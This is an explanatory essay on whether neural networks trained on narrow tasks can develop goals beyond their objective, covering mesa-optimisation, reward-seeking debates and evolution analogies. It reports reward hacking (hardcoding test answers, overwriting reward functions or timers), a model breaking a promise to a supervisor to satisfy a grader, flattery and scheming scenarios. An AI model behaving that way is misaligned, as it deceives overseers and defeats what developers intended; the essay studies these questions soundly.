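# Can a neural network trained on a narrow task develop goals beyond its training objective?

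## What does it mean for a trained network to have a goal of its own?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the program does some task well. Many networks learn only a narrow task, one with a fixed, limited set of inputs and outputs, such as choosing chess moves or labelling photographs. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, disagree about whether such training can leave a network with goals other than the task. Some expect this, at least when the task is hard, because a program that pursues goals is often a good solution and nothing guarantees that its goal matches the task exactly. Others think a network that has only ever learned chess has had no reason to develop any other goal. They disagree partly about what "goal" means and partly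 about how much of a network's internal workings training determines.

### How training works

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. The *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, on the blog Cold Takes, illustrates the procedure with just two parameters, using linear regression to fit a straight line y = ax + b to data. Each choice of a and b gives a candidate model, and the squared error (the square of the gap between prediction and truth) measures how well it fits.

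Suppose a is 3, b is 1, and the data contain the point x = 2, y = 10. The model predicts 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the error is −12 with respect to a and −6 with respect to b. A gradient step moves each parameter a short way against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 3.12 and b becomes 1.06, which raises the prediction to 7.3 and lowers the squared error to 7.29.

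A formula gives the best a and b for a straight line directly. No such formula exists for a large neural network, so the training algorithm, gradient descent, takes many small steps, adjusting all the weights at each one. The training objective is the quantity that guides these steps. Sometimes it is a loss, which training tries to lower. For example, a chess network's loss might be higher when it gives low probability to the move that a master played. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, which training tries to raise. A chess network might play whole games and earn a point for each win, and training would make the moves that led to wins more likely. In both cases, training tends to keep changes that improve the objective and undo those that worsen it. People call this tendency optimisation pressure.

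Engineers write and understand the code that adjusts a network's weights, but nobody chooses them individually. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the result "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and put the network to use. The network is then a policy, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the network's output no longer depends on the training objective. A chess network in use, for example, receives no reward for winning and plays as it does because of the weights that training produced.

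### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to illustrate the central distinction between optimising and being optimised. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not optimise for anything because it runs no optimisation algorithm. Its designer did the optimising by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water.

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski and adds a harder case. If Filan's liver stopped working, his bank balance would suffer badly, and it is difficult to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance much. Judged only by its results, the liver would count as a device for maximising his bank balance, which is absurd. One might exclude a bottle cap because it is too simple for talk of goals to help predict its behaviour, but a liver is not that simple.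 Filan concludes that a definition of optimisation should refer to a system's internal workings, though he says he has no satisfactory definition to offer.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent, which they call the base optimiser, qualifies because it searches through possible weights and scores them by the training objective. The network it produces might qualify too, for instance by searching through possible moves and ranking them. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because this optimiser sits one layer below training instead of one layer above it. It chooses between actions by ranking them against an internal objective, which is a representation of an outcome. The network as a whole runs the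 search, so the definition doesn't require a separate agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy. The first equation describes training, which picks the weights whose policy scores best on the training objective, O_base. The second describes the network, which, given its weights, adopts the policy that scores best on its internal objective, O_mesa. Training therefore evaluates O_mesa only through the behaviour it produces. The equations are idealised because they assume that the network pursues its internal objective perfectly.

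### Two senses of "goal"

In the behavioural sense, a goal is an outcome that a system reliably brings about despite varied starting points and obstacles. The idea goes back at least to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), whose main example was a chess computer. The best programs were already too complex for an opponent to predict from their code or circuits, but the opponent could predict their moves by assuming that the machine would make the most rational move, given the goal of checkmate. Dennett added that this does not mean the machine really has desires, since people ascribe desires to it only because doing so gives correct predictions.

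In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares similarly uses "want" to mean that a system keeps reorienting towards an outcome whatever gets in the way. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of how well the hypothesis that a policy is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions. The measure allows for every level of competence, so a policy that pursues a goal badly can still count as goal-directed.

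In the internal sense, a system has a goal only if it internally represents an objective. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies such representations by how they control behaviour and how they combine with knowledge and with each other. For example, someone who has the goals of running the Boston marathon and avoiding injury can combine them and aim to run it uninjured. Finding an outcome represented in a network is not enough to show that the outcome is a goal. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about, which is an important difference. Behaviour often does not reveal a system's goals either. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels the highway as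 the destination. A bystander could not tell from the flight that the drone's goal was harmless and its beliefs were wrong.

A thermostat shows how a system can have a goal in one sense but not the other. It holds a house between 70°F and 74°F through changing weather, which is a goal in a modest behavioural sense. But the simplest kind contains only a strip of two metals that bends with heat and trips a switch. Yudkowsky and Soares call its behaviour "wantlike", but note in *The Road to Wanting* that it neither predicts consequences nor searches through actions. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. On the demanding reading, then, it has no internal objective. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly does represent one temperature and aim at another, in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind.

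Behaviour is also a less reliable guide to whether a system has a goal than it seems. Levine suggests connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. A drop in temperature would then trigger cooling, making the room even colder. A system would need some model of cause and effect to keep succeeding after such rewirings.

A chess engine can have a goal in the behavioural sense, the internal sense, or both, depending on its design. IBM's Deep Blue had both, because it searched a tree of possible moves and steered the board towards winning positions. A network that picks its move directly from the position might be just as hard to stop from reaching checkmate, yet contain no search and no representation of winning, so it would have only the behavioural goal. A weak engine could have only the internal goal if it searched for checkmate on every move but lost every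 game.

The engine also pursues a win tenaciously only within the game, and it has no aims outside it. As a commenter on Soares's post pointed out, it does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that arguments about risk can shift from one meaning of "want" to another. If a system "wants" X only in the sense that it proposes good, adaptable plans for X when asked, its user can change what it wants by asking for something else. Worries about AI systems with goals of their own are about aims that users cannot redirect so easily. A system's skill at carrying out requests is not enough to show that it has such an aim.

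### Three ways to go beyond the objective

A badly chosen training objective is a different problem from a network developing a goal of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. If the feedback rewarded persuasion, a network that learned to persuade has not gone beyond its objective, even though the people who set the objective did not intend that result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) stresses that a network can acquire the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one perfectly. This can happen in at least three ways.

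A trained network's goal may be a proxy, something that coincides with the training objective during training but can differ from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. Its goal differs from the one its designers had in mind but is no more ambitious, because it still only involves reaching things in mazes.

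A network can have a goal of its own in the sense that it pursues the aim it was trained on outside the task's setting. A chess network, for example, might still aim to win, but by any available means, including interfering with the computer that keeps score or arranging to meet weaker opponents. Its goal has grown in scope, which is the range of situations, times and means over which the system pursues it. Time is especially important in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines how a model might come to care about what happens after the episode, the stretch of activity whose results training uses to score its behaviour.

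In one sense, a network would have a goal of its own if it valued, for its own sake, something its task never involved, such as a chess network that valued money or its own survival. If the network sought money only to win more games, money would be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve another goal, and the case would be one of winning by other means.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. An agent that chases red objects shows that training can instil a proxy goal, but not that the agent would try to affect anything outside the maze. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about degree in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. In his view, the known cases of learned goals going astray,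 many of them in very simple systems, fall far short of showing the far-reaching goals that catastrophic scenarios require. The inference also fails in the other direction, since a chess program that never tries to affect anything outside the game may still be pursuing a proxy goal within it.

The scope of a goal is hard to observe in a single setting. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what a mouse heading for cheese is after. It might be after this piece or any piece, now or later, and it might or might not go for cheese in a different maze. A run in the original maze cannot distinguish these possibilities. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for at least some of their questions, since an experimenter can swap the cheese or change the maze and watch what the mouse does.

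### The argument from optimisation pressure

The case for expecting goals beyond the objective has several authors and no canonical form. Its main steps are these:

1. Training selects for performance. It keeps whatever changes to the weights improve the training objective.
2. On hard tasks, this selects networks that pursue goals. Yudkowsky and Soares put it broadly in their *Resources for Chapter 3*: building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things.
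3. The goal need only agree with the training objective in training. Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to collect gold coins. If coins are the only round gold things it ever meets, the goal of collecting round gold things earns full reward.
4. So the goal may differ from the training objective, or be wider than it.
5. A capable system will then act on that goal outside the task. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that highly general future systems could learn goals that generalise beyond the situations of their training, and could pursue them by seeking power.

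The opposite argument starts from the same premise, that training rewarded only the task. A chess network was never rewarded for acquiring money or staying switched on, so nothing in training pushed it toward those aims. If the network has any goal, then, that goal can only be chess.

Some versions of this view deny more than others. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) rejects only the idea that AI would have an impulse to dominate others, since AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to it. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, goes further, arguing that a computer follows instructions and that behaviour that looks goal-directed is a property of the training, not evidence of independent agency. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a more limited doubt, about ability rather than goals. It accepts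 that a narrow system may adapt its behaviour to achieve goals in chess or Go, but notes that the system may lack the capacity to act coherently in more general settings.

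## Does a network come to want the reward it was trained on?

If training keeps whatever raises a network's reward, we might guess that the network will end up wanting reward. People who train AI systems often talk as if it does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that cannot yet solve its training problems but can earn part of the reward by putting a number in a box. According to the guide, the model "will chase" this formatting reward, so it learns to produce neat, confident answers that are still wrong.

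Saying that a network wants its reward may be harmless shorthand. Taken literally, it means that a chess network wants the point it earns for a win, and would perhaps take the point without winning if it could. Whether we should expect training to produce that desire depends on how reward changes the weights.

### One step of training

The simplest case is REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It belongs to the policy-gradient family of methods, which adjust a network's weights directly to make rewarded actions more probable. After the network takes an action and the training code computes a reward, the update is:

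change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The weight update is Δθ = α · r · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s), where θ is the weights, α is the learning rate (the step size), r is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability fastest.

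A minimal policy has two actions, left and right, and one adjustable number for each. These numbers, called logits, are raw scores that a standard formula turns into probabilities. If the logits for left and right are z₁ and z₂, the probability of left is e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂). If both logits start at 0, each action starts with a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the network goes left and receives a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of left is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left logit and −0.5 for the right one. The update multiplies this gradient by the reward and the learning rate, so the logits become 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of left rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. If the network goes left again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.82.

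A first reward of 2 would have moved the logits to 1 and −1 and the probability of left to 0.88, the same result as doubling the learning rate. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability of left to 0.27. Reward multiplies the update, so it determines the size of the step and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The policy still consists of two numbers, neither of which represents reward.

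*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes REINFORCE as gradient ascent on expected reward, and the example shows this. If going left always earns a reward of 1 and going right always earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of going left, and its slope with respect to the left logit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average update is also 0.25, because the network goes left half the time, which raises the logit by 0.5, and right the other half, which leaves it unchanged. So the training algorithm raises expected reward, but the network it adjusts need not contain anything about reward.

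The formatting example works the same way. Training makes boxed answers more likely because they earn reward, but correct answers are so rare that there are almost none to reinforce. A network with no notion of reward would behave just as the guide describes. The formula doesn't rule out a network that represents reward and aims at it, but it doesn't explain why one would appear.

### The case against reward as the goal

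The best-known argument from these mechanics is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where Alex Turner predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". Turner, an AI safety researcher, says he believed the opposite while doing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing its task without reward. A person with the same kind of preference would rather have the pleasure of pizza than the pizza. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

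Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen responses to those things. The robot might later learn that the button delivers reward. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, given that its training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward. A clever enough robot would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish.

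That last step requires the robot to understand its own training, which a narrow network usually can't do. It also requires that the robot hasn't already pressed the button by accident. Turner grants that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. If "left" in the two-action example were replaced with "press the button", the arithmetic would be the same. A network trained that way could meet his definition of a reward optimiser, at least in that setting, even though it consists of only two logits.

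The fact that training selects networks for high reward does not imply that they seek it, although people often reply that it does. Turner thinks the same argument would wrongly imply that people generally aim to pass on their genes, since evolution selected our ancestors for doing so. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for any proxy that always accompanies reward, such as redness in the maze where every door was red. Turner doesn't claim that networks never come to seek reward, and these arguments don't show it.

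He also considers proofs that certain algorithms end up with the highest-reward policy available. One of these, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach your present location in the table, and an agent following the resulting policy would set off to get the drug. Turner answers that real agents will not explore so exhaustively, since an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

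This answer is weaker for narrow tasks, since a chess network can lose a million simulated games without harm. But an ordinary chess simulation has no equivalent of the drug, because no legal sequence of moves earns the reward for winning without a win. The policy with the highest reward is therefore very good at chess.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes trained agents from the systems that train them. The training system runs agents, records the results and computes better weights. It uses rewards to determine how to adjust the agents, but rewards "are not sources of value for agents", which can act without them. Drexler adds that large training systems pool experience from many copies running in parallel, so updates to one copy's weights may reflect what other copies did.

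Drexler's evidence also bears on Turner's claim that reward does not measure how good an outcome is. Networks that learn several Atari games at once receive scores on very different scales. Drexler reports that researchers had to keep adjusting these scores to make them useful training signals, and could not simply rescale them and add them up as if they measured value. He does not conclude that such systems are safe, since people can merge the levels he distinguishes, for instance by giving a reinforcement-learning system internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts.

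### Systems that do pursue reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay restricting it to model-free policy-gradient methods. Model-free methods learn which actions to take without learning to predict their consequences. Examples include REINFORCE and a later refinement, PPO, which developers have often used to train language models. Critics complained that readers had drawn a much broader conclusion, and that the restriction excluded the most worrying systems.

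Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and one of the most persistent critics, first offered AlphaZero as a counterexample. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network learns from the results of games to estimate how good each position is, and the search favours moves that lead to positions with high estimates. Turner replied that the search mostly relies on what the network has learned, and that the network might have learned to value something that went along with winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that a long enough search reaches the end of the game, where the real result corrects any errors in the estimates. When they are ahead, Go programs of this kind will give up territory to make victory safer, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

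Gwern seems right that AlphaZero as a whole pursues winning and not piece-counting. But its engineers wrote the game's rules and the scoring of finished games into the search. The example shows that people can build a system that pursues the outcome it is rewarded for, but it leaves open whether training alone would give a network that aim. Some networks do learn to plan without a built-in search. AlphaZero also never faces Turner's choice between reward and the task, because winning a game and scoring a win are the same event in its search.

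Gwern's other counterexample answers that difficulty about engineering, since no one writes the search by hand. In it, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. A second network has a memory and receives the history of its own rewards as input. It is trained by the same method, but the levers swap from time to time during training. Afterward, with its weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the correct one. REINFORCE has produced a network that itself learns from reward, which is called meta-learning. Drexler also lists learning algorithms among the products of reinforcement learning.

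So a model-free training method can produce a network that follows reward, and a blanket claim that it cannot is wrong even with the restriction Turner added. The example does depend on the network receiving its rewards as an input, and on the levers swapping often enough during training that tracking recent rewards improved its results. A chess network that sees only the board meets neither condition. A network might produce this behaviour by estimating the probability that a swap has occurred and choosing the lever with the best prospects, or by following a crude rule such as "switch after several failures". Gwern notes that once the more elaborate calculation had served its purpose, a rule like this could replace it and use less computation.

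Another objection is that researchers keep the methods that produce high-scoring policies, so the field as a whole exerts a pressure towards reward that is absent from any single update. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to create policies that care about reward. Drexler, describing the same process, emphasises that algorithms survive by winning developers' approval, which depends on novelty and promise as well as performance. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that developers also test models before release and change their training in response. A model that openly sought reward at the expense of what its developers wanted might score well in training but never be released. Pressure from researchers can therefore work against reward-seeking as well as for it. In a narrow domain such as chess, choosing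 methods that get higher scores may only make models play better, without making them care about reward.

### Gaming a task and valuing reward

By 2025 language models were regularly finding ways to score well without doing what their developers intended, which people called reward hacking. Many took this as a refutation of Turner. He replied that the term covers both finding an unintended solution to a task and seeking the reward itself. A model does the first when it writes the expected test answers into its program instead of code that works them out, and the second when it overwrites its reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner's thesis was about valuing reward itself, and he argued that nearly all the observed cases were unintended solutions.

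He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually into modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This low rate is evidence against a strong general desire for reward, though other training that discouraged tampering could also explain it.

It is not always clear whether a model has tampered with its reward. One commenter raised the case of a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer to read zero. This counts as tampering with the reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but not if it only supplies the function with information. Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters in practice, because a model in use normally has no reward number to overwrite. It matters at least for precautions, because developers need to secure the computer that calculates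 the reward signal if models value the signal itself. If models keep learning while in use, there will be a signal to tamper with then too.

Turner changed his mind about part of the argument. He had thought that a network would have no concept of reward when reinforcement learning began, so there would be no thoughts of reward for the updates to strengthen. But language models first learn to predict text, including text about AI and reward, so they already have the concept when reinforcement learning starts. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may come to act it out. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He says a system would prove him wrong if, after ordinary reinforcement learning, it tried to influence the reward signal itself and preferred more reward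 to completing the task in over 70% of cases across varied tasks.

### Looking for reward-seeking in a trained model

Mallen and Shlegeris explain why the answer might depend on how varied the training is. They treat training as a process that strengthens patterns of computation according to the behaviour they cause. A motive to get reward can do very well under this process, but so can a set of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reader in conversation. So can some long-term goal that gives a model a reason to score well for now. The general motive has an advantage over the narrower ones whenever training introduces a kind of task they don't cover, provided the model can tell what will earn reward there. If developers use only a few reward functions, the narrower motives may be enough. A narrow task is the extreme case, because training on one fixed reward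 does little to favour a general interest in reward over the specific skill.

The best direct test so far used a broadly trained model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning, without safety training. They tested whether the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers want act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so watching the model work would not settle the question.

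So the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on invented documents which said, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. If each copy then tended to use the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was favouring the grader's preferences over the leadership's. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, this tendency grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during this training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

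Højmark and colleagues then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before it read any documents was close to 87%, so the documents mainly changed its behavior when they said that the grader rewarded honesty.

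These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also do not meet Turner's standard. In the promise test, the model completed its task when it sided with a grader that rewarded completion, so it never had to choose between reward and the task, and it did not try to alter the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues do not claim to show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or sought it for some further purpose. But in this run, reinforcement learning seems to have made the model's beliefs about reward affect its behavior more, which counts against the view that reward only builds habits and never becomes something a model takes into account.

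The objections do not refute Turner's central point that a training objective does not become a network's goal just because it was used in training. The stronger claim, that networks will not learn to seek reward, is an empirical prediction that may hold for some systems and not others. A network trained only on chess positions is unlikely to seek reward, because it typically has no input containing information about reward, no earlier training from which to learn the concept, and no variety of tasks to make the concept useful.

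## Does pressure to perform well produce a network that pursues goals?

A network that doesn't pursue reward could still pursue another goal, such as checkmate. According to step 2 of the argument from optimisation pressure, hard tasks make this likely, because networks that pursue goals do better at them. Step 2 might be only about behaviour, or it might mean that the network contains an internal objective and searches for ways to achieve it. The behavioural claim is much easier to defend.

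### Long tasks and persistence

Soares argues for the behavioural claim by considering long-horizon tasks, such as large engineering projects, which take many steps and keep running into unexpected problems. A system that drifted towards a different target after each setback would never finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting", which is why he regards the link between wanting and success at long tasks as almost a tautology. He thinks wanting comes in degrees, and that chess programs already show some of it because they reach winning positions whatever their opponents do.

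Soares separately claims that the target need not be the one that training rewarded, though he says he offers even less argument for this. The near-tautology doesn't support this claim. If a system finishes every project despite setbacks, this shows that it reliably pursues finished projects, but not whether it pursues anything else.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why selection might favour networks that pursue goals. A driver who learns the street map can plan a route between any two points, instead of memorising a new list of turns for each journey. Yudkowsky and Soares think systems similarly gain a lot by relying less on memorised responses and more on predicting consequences and looking for actions that lead to good ones.

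Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between following a routine and pursuing an outcome with a wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check it, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. She behaved more as if she were pursuing an outcome, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she might only have had another rule for what to do when a routine fails.

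Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, argues that curing ageing would probably take a dogged, strategic system, and that curing cancer might too. But it allows that good intuitions about drugs might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease. That would mean a task can be beyond human experts without requiring anything that looks like wanting.

### When searching beats memorising

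The claim about internal search needs a different argument, and Hubinger and colleagues give the most detailed one. They start from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of optimisation. Training can do this by working out good responses in advance, or it can produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that works them out when it needs them.

They compare the options with a toy model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities left. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Any bits spent on prepared responses have to be divided among the N situations. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives a total of

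(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the value of x that makes this largest.

Suppose that P is 100 and, purely for illustration, that f(x) is x². With one situation, prepared responses alone provide 100 bits, and adding the best amount of search raises this to only 100.25. With 20 situations, prepared responses alone provide 5 bits each, while using all of P for search provides 10. Search becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied.

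Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. The most important for narrow tasks is that each situation needs a completely different policy. Most chess positions after the opening are new, but they have a lot in common, so a habit such as moving an attacked queen to safety helps in millions of them. Prepared responses can therefore cover more of chess than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues still thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Researchers have since investigated this prediction by looking inside game-playing networks.

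A second reason training might produce search is that search is compact. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on a single long and complicated maze. A description of every turn might be longer than a general method for solving mazes, so training might find the general method. The network could then solve mazes it had never seen. A narrow task can therefore produce search, at least in principle. Tic-tac-toe probably wouldn't, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

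A network's design and training also affect whether it learns to search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but any limit on size favours compact solutions. Memory makes search easier because the network can save intermediate results and continue its calculation later. A penalty on computing time discourages search because prepared responses are faster. If engineers have already built a search into the system, as they did with AlphaZero, there is less need for the network to learn one. Training a network to predict people may also favour search, because people plan and the network could reuse what it learns about planning.

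Gradient descent must also be able to reach the search procedure through small improvements. This could be difficult because half a search algorithm may be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that partial planning does help, because if it gave no benefit below the human level, mice would have kept brains that were as small and used as little energy as those of spiders. This is some evidence that brains can develop planning gradually, but gradient descent may not be able to follow the same path.

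Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the concept of mesa-optimisation, recommend keeping tasks highly restricted, for instance by building many separate AI services instead of one general system. So they expected narrow training to make mesa-optimisation less likely.

### The analogy with evolution

Defenders of step 2 often cite evolution as a precedent. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on their genes, and some came to pursue goals. Those goals were not genetic fitness, so defenders also use this history to support the later step that a network's goals may differ from its training objective.

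In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the example of squirrels. A squirrel that hid nuts was more likely to survive the winter and breed in spring. A squirrel could in principle want only to pass on its genes and hide nuts as part of a plan to do so, but it would need to understand winter, food and reproduction. An urge to hide nuts was enough, and evolution could produce it much more easily.

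Human tastes have a similar history. Sweet foods tended to be nutritious, and good nutrition tended to improve fitness, so a liking for sweetness was a useful proxy for both. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. When people became clever enough to make new foods, some of the tastiest were bad for them. People also invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

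Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works the same way, by strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves performance. They suspect this is why chatbots flatter their users. Training often rewarded flattery, and a tendency to flatter was easier to produce than a concern for users that would lead to praise only when it helps them.

Even if we accept the analogy with evolution, it gives step 2 limited support. Evolution also produced plants, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as having no goals and following responses that evolution selected in advance. They present the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that such things can happen, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

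They also argue that planners are less likely to arise in neural networks than in evolved brains. Evolution selects DNA, which has to specify a brain indirectly and in little space, and this favours compact solutions such as a general ability to plan. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so compact solutions have less of an advantage.

### Objections to the analogy

The best-known criticism is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). It is mainly aimed at the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but its argument also applies to goals. Evolution selects genes that set up a learning process, and that process then adjusts the connections in each brain. Pope calculates that, at a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most of what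 the brain has learned is lost when its owner dies. Training a neural network isn't divided into two processes like this, because gradient descent directly adjusts the network that people will use.

Pope considers ancient and modern humans to be separate training runs, because each person alive today learned their desires in the modern world, rather than learning them on the savanna and then moving to a city. If one network learned in one environment and then behaved differently in another, we could say that its goals had generalised badly. But in his view, the difference in behaviour between ancient and modern humans is not evidence of what one trained system will do in new conditions.

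According to a summary of his *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope also points out that evolution could not select against a craving for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers can penalise an AI system for unwanted behaviour. This gives them an advantage over evolution, but only for behaviour that appears while they are still training or testing the system.

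Another objection is that evolution, unlike AI training, had no constant target. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives the example of a picture-classifying network, whose developers always select for correct classification. If fitness only measures how strongly evolution is selecting, and the traits selected for vary, then an AI system should be more likely than an animal to do what its makers selected it to do.

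Some defenders accept that the processes differ but deny that this matters. One such defender, a speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, argues that nothing in human motivation represents genetic fitness, and that parental love has become less closely tied to fitness as industrial society has given parents more options. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* instead disputes Pope's history, particularly his claim that what other animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when they die.

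Pope's conclusion that the human case provides no evidence seems too strong. If humans had turned out to care most about having descendants, that would have been somewhat reassuring about AI, so the fact that they don't should be slightly worrying. But Pope's distinction does make the analogy a much weaker guide to what a particular network will learn.

*The evolution argument sucks*, another critical post, offers no better analogy, but a commenter on it proposes comparing AI training with learning during a single human life, when the brain's reward circuits shape a person's values. This is closer to how networks learn, and the commenter thinks it doesn't lead to the same conclusions as the evolution analogy. People still develop goals, though, so the new comparison changes which goals we should expect more than whether we should expect any. It also fits narrow training poorly, because a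 human life involves an extremely wide range of tasks.

### Selection for usefulness

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) objects to the analogy between evolution and AI training because the two select for different things. An organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies all its other traits. AI developers select weights, architectures and training methods for task performance, and the training objective does not include a particular system's continued existence. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often weakening traits the animals would need in the wild.

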